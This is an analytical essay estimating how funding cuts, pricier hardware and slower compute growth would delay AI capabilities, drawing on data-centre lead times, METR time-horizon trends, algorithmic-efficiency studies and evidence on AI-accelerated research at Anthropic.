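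The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, cost nearly $10 billion. A cluster a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and a mistake at that scale would be ruinous. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the products earn, and then decide whether to continue.

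A simple example shows why investing in stages is attractive. Suppose a $1 trillion buildout has a 30 percent chance of being worth $3 trillion and is otherwise worthless. Investors who pay for it all at once lose $100 billion on average. If spending the first $100 billion reveals which outcome they face, they lose that amount 70 percent of the time and gain $2 trillion the other 30 percent, for an average gain of $530 billion. But they have to build the first part and sell its output before they find out.

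Labs face the same problem when they sign contracts for compute. Anthropic's finance chief, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026), said that small changes in monthly growth compound until "the range of outcomes starts to be really, really wide" one to two years out. Buying too cautiously can also hurt a lab. Kim writes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic underestimated demand and is likely to suffer for having bought less compute than OpenAI.

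### A year longer for every tenfold increase

Edelman and Ho estimated the lead time for each size of investment from its main constraint:

| Main constraint | A lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
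| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho project that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

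If investors wait for the results of each step before funding the next, the delays add up to about five years, even though the lead time itself grows by only 1.8 years, one for each tenfold increase between $15 billion and $1 trillion. OpenAI needs 5.3 steps of 2.2-fold each to cover that range, and each step used to take a year. If the extra wait per step rises steadily from zero to 1.8 years, it averages 0.9 years, for a total of 4.9 years over the 5.3 steps.

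The projection therefore depends heavily on investors waiting to see whether one cluster pays off before they fund the next. If they don't wait, a longer lead time doesn't have to slow growth, because they can order earlier. Edelman and Ho partly concede this, saying that better benchmarks, or a reliable relation between compute and economic value, could let investors judge returns before a product is on sale.

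Edelman and Ho also concede that lead times can shrink. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could spend heavily to speed things up. Robots might eventually make construction faster too. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, but think the lead time might grow by as little as four months per tenfold increase. By the calculation above, the trillion-dollar cluster would then be delayed by 1.6 years instead of 4.9.

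### What companies have built since

Labs' compute has so far grown faster than the projection. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Edelman and Ho's method implies a rate slightly below 2.2-fold a year by now.

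Edelman and Ho's lead times have held up better. The Abilene campus reached its planned capacity, equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly two and a half years after construction began. Five other Stargate sites of more than a gigawatt each, which broke ground between mid-2025 and early 2026, are due in late 2028, about three years after they started. But Colossus 2 grew faster, going from no capacity in February 2025 to the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s by late 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, while Epoch AI's June 2026 list has it becoming the world's largest data center in January 2028.

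Labs can also grow faster than these lead times allow by taking over existing capacity. Anthropic agreed to rent all of the original Colossus data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which required no new construction. Anthropic and OpenAI together used only 15–20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and keep growing a third faster than the total, they will use about 80 percent within five years, and well before then their growth will depend on how fast the industry as a whole adds capacity. Quarterly additions to the world's AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and there is some sign of slowing, but it isn't statistically significant. The slowdown has not come as soon as Edelman and Ho expected, but it is too early to say they were wrong about it.

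### What a lab can fall back on

The largest buffer is capacity under construction. *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that over 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity was being built worldwide at the end of September 2025, about three-quarters of it in the United States. The sites on Epoch AI's June 2026 list are due to add roughly 17 million H100-equivalents between January 2027 and April 2028, compared with the total of about 20 million that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Some of these sites will be late, and some may have funding for the building but not for the chips.

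A lab can also increase its training compute without new chips by moving compute from other work. If training takes 25 percent of the lab's compute, raising that share to 50 percent doubles its training compute. Edelman and Ho estimated in 2025 that labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years this way, though labs may have made some of that shift since then.

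A lab has to take the compute from its other work, such as experiments or inference. If it cuts experiments, its researchers will find fewer ways to improve their algorithms. Demand for compute already exceeded supply in April 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), so if the lab cuts inference, it has to turn away paying customers, whose revenue a lab short of cash can hardly afford to lose.

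Renting is the fastest way for a lab to get more compute. But the hourly rent for an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and much of the capacity is under contract to other users. A slump could make renting easier by forcing weaker AI companies to give up their chips, provided the lab could still pay for them.

### If all new funding stopped today

If every lender, investor and company board honoured its signed commitments but approved nothing new from December 5, 2026, how soon compute growth slowed would depend on whether companies could still order chips for buildings they had already funded.

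The table assumes that the world's AI compute would otherwise keep growing 2.5-fold a year and that no chips wear out. In the milder case, companies keep buying chips but start no new buildings. A third of planned capacity takes one year to build, a third takes two and a third takes three. In the harsher case, companies also stop ordering chips. They have already ordered six months ahead, as in Edelman and Ho's estimate, and need three months to get the chips running.

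| World AI compute at year end (2026 = 100) | No freeze | No new buildings | No new buildings or chip orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 250 | 250 | 199 |
| 2028 | 625 | 500 | 199 |
| 2029 | 1,563 | 813 | 199 |

If a funding cut stops only new buildings, growth in the supply of compute first slows around the start of 2028, from 2.5-fold a year to twofold. This roughly matches the view of Todd, a writer on AI, that past investment has already locked in much of the growth and a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect.

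If chip orders stop as well, the drop comes slightly sooner and is much sharper:

- **December 2026 to September 2027:** Chips that companies have already received or ordered keep coming online, and the world's compute doubles.
- **October 2027:** Growth stops. Many buildings are finished, or nearly so, but have no chips.
- **Mid-2028:** A lab that has been raising training's share of its compute from 25 to 50 percent runs out of room. Doubling the share replaces about nine months of growth at the old rate, so this is when its training compute stops growing.
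- **Early 2029:** A lab that could also double its compute by renting from others would reach the same point about nine months later.

Chip orders in 2026 may cover more than six months. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, five times the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the latest quarter. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the industry plans well ahead. If companies' orders cover a full year, growth stops in about March 2028 instead.

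A real shock would probably be less abrupt, because companies with plenty of cash would keep ordering. But its effects could start earlier than in the table, since some lenders and tenants would use missed deadlines to get out of their contracts.

A short freeze might do little harm to projects that are already waiting for something other than funding. Alex Cordovil of the research firm Dell'Oro, quoted by IEEE ComSoc, sees delivery as the main uncertainty, because equipment, construction workers, grid connections and local consent are all in short supply. A developer that can't get power until 2029 loses nothing if its loan arrives six months late. But a project that was ready to start would open about six months late if it went six months without funding. The shortfall in compute would appear in late 2027 or 2028, perhaps long after lenders had resumed lending.

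## Estimating how much less compute would delay AI capabilities

Estimating how much a compute shortage would delay AI capabilities requires a measure of capability and a rule that links it to compute. The usual measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.

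METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR gives the model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to do most of them too. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. That length is the time people need, not the time the model spends working, and the model's chance of success can vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

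### Why the horizon should grow in proportion to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link the time horizon to compute with two equations. The first is

Y = F(A·C)

where Y is the horizon, C is the compute that goes into training and A is algorithmic efficiency. A·C is therefore effective compute, and F can be any smooth function of it. The other equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

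dA/dt = k·A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here E is the compute a lab spends on experiments and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times the experimental compute to double its rate of improvement. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

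g_A = k·E^λ / A^β

If algorithms improve very fast for a while, A^β outgrows E^λ and g_A falls. If they improve slowly, g_A rises. It settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means λ·g_E = β·g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β)·g_E

Labs' compute is growing so quickly that half of this adjustment takes only months.

When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so effective compute grows at g_C + g_A. If each 1 percent of extra effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε percent, then

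g_Y = ε·(g_C + g_A)

Finally, suppose a lab always splits its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both then grow at the same rate g, and

g_Y = ε·(1 + λ/β)·g

A shortage of compute therefore slows a lab's progress in two ways. The lab trains its models with less compute, and it runs fewer experiments, so its algorithms improve more slowly.

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. If g_Y and g were both constant, ε was too. If ε stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

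This conclusion depends on the equation for algorithms, which has experimental compute as its only input. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. The two steady trends alone can't establish the conclusion, because other things also grew steadily over the same years, including the number of AI researchers.

### A test on two families of models

If ε is constant, models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line on a log-log plot of horizon against training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred horizons from benchmark scores.

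The fit used 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark and one slope shared by all of them. The shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation that remained after accounting for the starting levels.

The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The ratio of data to model size therefore varied, and some sizes used their compute more efficiently than others. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating how much compute an efficiently trained model would have needed to reach the same prediction error, which raised the R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so a lab that trains with ten times the compute and the same algorithms gets a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

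The fit holds over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, which is encouraging, but it comes from only two families. It also tests only half of the model. Each family uses the same algorithms throughout, so comparing its members can't show whether a lab with fewer experiments would have discovered those algorithms later.

### From OpenAI's plans to dates

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its past rate and that compute would keep growing at its 2029–30 pace after 2030. With these inputs, compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then slows.

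Models then reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because models reach the easier ones while compute is still growing fast. It is also longer if the flattening among the largest models was real. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns to compute, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

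These dates already look too late. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current fit for the period since 2023 as 129 days (95 percent confidence interval 104 to 158). At that pace the horizon grows sevenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the 210-day pace.

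Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon has kept doubling every 129 days, the best models have now reached about 60 hours and will reach a working month, or 167 hours, around June 2027.

Nobody can check this directly, because METR considers its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that even for Opus 4.6 the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest capability update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). When METR (2026) corrected one statistical mistake, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 percent.

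The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

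Growth in compute spending has sped up as well. Edelman and Ho estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's spending was growing 2.2-fold a year, but it tripled in 2026. If price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year, OpenAI's physical compute now grows about fourfold a year instead of threefold, which is 28 percent faster in the logarithmic terms the model uses. The horizon's doubling time has fallen from 210 days to 129, which makes its growth 63 percent faster, so compute seems to explain less than half of the acceleration.

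Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, may explain the rest. Labs greatly increased the share of compute they give it, and they often use it on programming tasks much like METR's. That boost would be temporary, since the share can't rise forever. Another possible explanation is AI's own contribution to research, which might keep growing. Either would violate the assumption that horizon growth depends on compute growth alone.

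Labs may also have more money of their own than Whitfill and colleagues could have known. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Even so, OpenAI's plans imply a slowdown. In July it projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030. If it spent all of that on compute, its compute spending would grow sevenfold from $50 billion in 2026, or 1.63-fold a year. Horizon growth would then average just over half its present rate. This probably wouldn't delay a one-month horizon much, because that is due soon, but milestones that today's trend places in the 2030s would come years later.

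### Three shocks, in months

The same reasoning gives the delay from a financial shock. Suppose a shock leaves a lab with m times less compute than it planned, and its compute then grows at the planned rate g. The lab reaches every later level of compute

ln(m) / g

years late, where ln is the natural logarithm. If spending grows 2.2-fold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, compute grows 2.97-fold, and g is ln(2.97), or 1.09.

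If hardware costs 30 percent more and the lab's budget is fixed, m is 1.3 and the delay is 0.24 years, or about three months. For the $15 billion cluster described earlier, a rise in the cost of capital from 7 to 15 percent would cause this delay, while a rise from 7 to 8 percent would cause a delay of about 12 days. The delay does not grow over time, so after the larger rise the lab's models would reach every later milestone about three months late.

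A one-year freeze in spending causes a longer delay. The lab spends the same amount two years in a row, then resumes increasing its spending 2.2-fold a year. Better chips still give it 1.35 times as much compute in the freeze year as in the year before, but it falls behind its original path by a factor of 2.2, a delay of 0.72 years, or about nine months. If investors later let the lab make up the missing spending, most of the delay would disappear.

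Halved compute growth, by contrast, puts the lab further behind each year. Its compute grows 1.72-fold a year, which means its spending rises by 28 percent a year instead of 120 percent. The time to every later milestone doubles. If the best models have a 60-hour horizon now, they would reach a horizon of one working month at the end of 2027 instead of mid-2027, and one working year (2,000 hours) in mid-2030 instead of late 2028.

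The delays grow over time. When compute falls short, training runs shrink immediately, but the lab still has the algorithms it discovered before the shock. With Whitfill and colleagues' values for λ and β, only about half of the three-month delay appears at first. The rest accumulates, probably over a year or so, because the lab runs fewer experiments and therefore discovers new algorithms later.

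Faster planned growth changes the results only slightly. If spending would otherwise have tripled each year, the delay from more expensive hardware falls to 2.3 months and the delay from a freeze rises to 9.4 months.

These one-off delays also don't depend on whether the time horizon is a good measure of capability, since ε doesn't appear in the formula. A lab with less compute goes through the same stages, only later. This is helpful because the measure has serious critics. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so part of the past growth in horizons may have been easy to achieve.

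Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, AI that can do a month of real research is much further away than METR's trend implies. More expensive hardware would still delay it by three months, but halving compute growth would double the wait, adding many more years than it would on METR's trend.

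### How much investment would be worthwhile

The shocks above are departures from what labs already plan to spend. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, instead calculates how much a hypothetical planner in control of the economy would invest in AI to maximise what people can consume over time. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises economic output, and some of that output pays for further investment.

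Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner's best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The figure is so high mainly because workers around the world earn roughly $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all of that work, getting there a year sooner would be worth a huge amount.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are likely to invest about $750 billion in 2026, or 3 percent of the planner's figure. If their spending grew 2.2-fold a year, it would take about four and a half years to reach that figure. If GATE were even roughly right, a credit squeeze would add months to a delay that is already years long.

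There are good reasons to doubt the figure. The same default settings produced economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which astonished the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast review of the model. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider that growth rate extremely unlikely. In the model, AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. The technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), adds that the model leaves out limits on training data and how AI markets work. Epoch AI recommends treating the results as a qualitative picture, not precise predictions.

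Potlogea and Ho tried to explain why real investors spend so much less. First-year investment hardly changed when they accounted for AI companies capturing only part of the benefit they create. When they also made the planner unsure how far automation could go, with even odds that AI would never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, the optimal level of investment fell to about 15 percent of world output. That is still far above actual spending, and they say they can't identify the main cause of the gap.

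GATE can't simulate a credit squeeze because its planner never has to borrow, but its result on uncertainty is still relevant. Doubt about how far automation can go cut the planner's investment by more than a third, whereas raising the cost of capital from 7 to 15 percent shrinks the $15 billion cluster by 23 percent. This suggests that investment could fall more if lenders lost confidence in AI's prospects than if they only charged higher rates.

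### Whether compute or researchers limit progress

The delay estimates assume that researchers make no difference to how fast algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which they do:

g_A = (λ/β)·((1−α)·g_E + α·g_L)

Here L is the amount of research labour and α is its share of the credit for new algorithms. They used estimates for OpenAI, where α is about 0.67, λ/β is about 0.95 and staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. Because hiring continues when compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45 percent instead of 50. If compute grows 2.97-fold a year, as in the shocks above, the same values give a fall of 41 percent. The fall would be larger if a squeeze also stopped the lab from hiring.

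At the opposite extreme, algorithms might improve at the same speed however little compute a lab has. Whitfill and colleagues infer that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year. If that rate continued despite a shock, the shock would slow progress only by shrinking training runs. The table compares the cases.

| Shock | Only compute improves algorithms | Researchers matter too | Algorithms improve regardless |
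|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs 30% more | 2.9 months | 2.4 months | 1.3 months |
| One-year spending freeze | 8.7 months | 7.2 months | 4.0 months |
| Halved compute growth | Waits 2 times as long | Waits 1.7 times as long | Waits 1.3 times as long |

If the assumption about compute is completely wrong, the one-off delays fall by a little more than half. The choice between the first two columns makes little difference.

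The best evidence on the role of labour comes from Anthropic, where AI has been taking over research work. METR staff spent eleven weeks there and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

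If compute were the only thing that improved algorithms, speeding up the researchers would have achieved nothing. The finding therefore counts against the strict version of the proportional model, but it is hard to judge how strongly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's spending on compute has also been growing fourfold a year, which could explain some of the acceleration.

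In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must be working. Training compute contributes part of total progress and is assumed not to have sped up, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and experimental compute matter equally (α = 0.5), labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra puts today's labour increase at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

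By this estimate, ten times the labour makes algorithms improve only about three times as fast, because the number of experiments hasn't increased. Compute still holds research back a great deal, but less than Whitfill and colleagues assumed. The calculation could overstate what more labour can do, since it assumes that clever researchers can always make up for missing experiments, which presumably stops being true at some point. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no sign of such a bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis as well.

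### If AI automates research before the shock bites

A lab with automated researchers would still depend on its supply of chips, because those researchers run on chips and with less compute it could run fewer of them.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers a lab can run grows with both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency. Then g_L is g + g_A, and the equation with labour becomes

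g_A = (λ/β)·g / (1 − α·λ/β)

With the OpenAI values, algorithms improve much faster than before, and effective compute grows 2.3 times as fast as it did with human researchers. Progress is again proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves progress, and the delays from more expensive hardware and a spending freeze return to about three and nine months, respectively. Each month of delay now loses the lab more than twice as much progress as it did with human researchers.

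The formula stops working if α·λ/β reaches 1. AI would then improve its own algorithms so quickly that progress would keep accelerating even on a fixed number of chips, which researchers call a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues assume this doesn't happen. The OpenAI values give 0.64, but they date from before AI did much of the research, and the calculation leaves out that newer models are better researchers as well as cheaper to run.

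A credit squeeze couldn't prevent that kind of acceleration by slowing compute growth, but having fewer chips would still make it slower. If λ is 1 and hardware costs 30 percent more, a process that would have taken a year would take about 16 months.

The date when AI research is automated may matter more than any of these parameters. Because of lead times, a funding cut today would not start to slow compute growth until around the start of 2028. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If that happens, the research would be almost fully automated before the compute shortage began.

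Suppose a lab is three years from a milestone at the old pace, and compute growth halves at the start of 2028, 13 months from now. Without a speed-up from AI, the lab reaches the milestone 23 months late. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress, the milestone is only 18 months away, and the lab reaches it five months late. A milestone that the lab reaches before 2028 isn't delayed.

Forecasters disagree about how likely this is. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The evidence from Anthropic has since made acceleration look more likely. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

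In Naam's data, by contrast, the length of real research tasks at OpenAI that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If this slower growth is typical, full automation is probably not coming in 2027, and the 23-month delay is the better estimate.

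## Better algorithms and inference as substitutes for capital

A lab that can't pay for more chips may still get more out of the ones it has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware supplies a factor of 1.5 and rising investment a factor of 2.5, which leaves about 2.7 for better algorithms. If investment stopped rising, hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about four each year, provided algorithms kept improving as fast without the extra money.

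### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given capability. If a model needs 100 units of training compute to reach some test score, and a year later a better method reaches the same score with 25, efficiency has quadrupled. Gains from better training data count too.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 230 models that researchers had tested on standard collections of text between 2012 and 2023. They started from an equation that predicts a model's error L from its size N and the amount of training text D:

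L = A/N^a + B/D^b

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" replaces the parameter count and training data size in a scaling law with "effective" values that grow exponentially with publication date, and fits their growth rates to the data. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), so efficiency nearly tripled each year.

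Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gives a best guess of tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The range is so wide partly because labs rarely publish how much compute they used. One common method is to find models that reach the same score with less compute over time, but a single pair of models can give an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would rise 244 million-fold. The statistical models avoid this problem but assume that every lab has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make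 Ho's 2024 growth rate as much as nine times too high.

Comparing GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-20b requires fewer assumptions. They took about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does far better on a broad knowledge test. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a two- to fivefold efficiency gain each year. A severalfold annual gain therefore seems a reasonable estimate, but none of these figures fully captures improvements in reinforcement learning and other training that comes after the initial training on text.

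### Gains that appear only at scale

Even if efficiency has been tripling every year, a lab whose compute stops growing may not be able to sustain that rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations from the period that Ho and colleagues had studied. Most of the innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their combined gain was less than a factor of ten.

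The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with transformers, the design behind almost all of today's language models. This gain grows with scale. A transformer needed about an eighth of the compute that an LSTM did to reach an easy target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. A 2022 correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text also helps more at large scale.

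Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the amount of compute that notable models used in 2023:

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Efficiency multiplied by |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total gain. For a tiny model trained with 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only about twentyfold over 11 years, or 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year at the 2023 scale.

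A lab whose compute stopped growing would keep the benefits it now gets from the transformer. But part of what researchers measured as algorithmic progress came from running the same algorithm on more compute, and that part would stop. The lab would also have more trouble finding an advance comparable to the transformer, because a method that works well only at scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, and a lab that can't afford large experiments may discard it.

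The extrapolation is long because the LSTM results cover compute only up to about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Data may be the most promising route for a lab short of capital. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of public model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. A lab can improve its data by filtering what it already has, which takes skilled work but no new cluster.

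However, Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text. A lab also can't keep filtering the same text forever, and new data costs money too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it.

### Researchers in place of experiments

A lab that cannot run as many experiments could try to choose them better, using more researchers or AI. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. Here, it is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. Compute and labour are good substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds research back however much the lab has of the other.

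Suppose researchers and experiments contribute equally to a lab's progress, and the lab loses half its experimental compute. To keep improving its algorithms at the same speed, it would need:

- 1.6 times as many researchers if the elasticity is 2.58
- twice as many if it is 1
- 3.8 times as many if it is 0.6
- an impossible number if it is zero.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research. They got both 2.58 and roughly zero from the same 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and the labs bought much more of it per employee. If any compute is useful for research, this implies that labs readily replace people with compute, and the elasticity is 2.58.

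Researchers may need experiments close in size to the latest model. Models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries. Labs still shifted their spending towards experiments, which suggests that people were a poor replacement for them. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

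Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They also had to assume that every lab's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, so the second estimate is especially fragile. The answer probably also depends on the type of research. A lab can test a data filter on small models, but it can't find out whether training stays stable on 100,000 chips without using many chips.

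A more direct test is whether better judgement saves compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. At least two experts tried each task. The model or expert only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone on a single Nvidia H100 chip, for at most 40 hours of chip time.

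Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is like taking 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

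A lab can't conclude from this that it needs 57 percent fewer chips. Jaffe and Sherburn measured time saved on the same chip, and a researcher learns more from experiments run one after another than from the same number run all at once. The tasks also had fast, reliable scoring, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although four tasks are too few for a statistically significant result.

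The AI models also succeeded mostly by combining and tuning known methods. Among 540 of their final submissions, none had a component that was new to the research literature. METR (2026) warns that agents may do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve algorithms that experts have already heavily optimised.

METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, and METR asked the models to improve a highly optimised version. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, AI agents have made only small contributions so far. People need roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent improvement, and they spend most of that time on ideas that fail.

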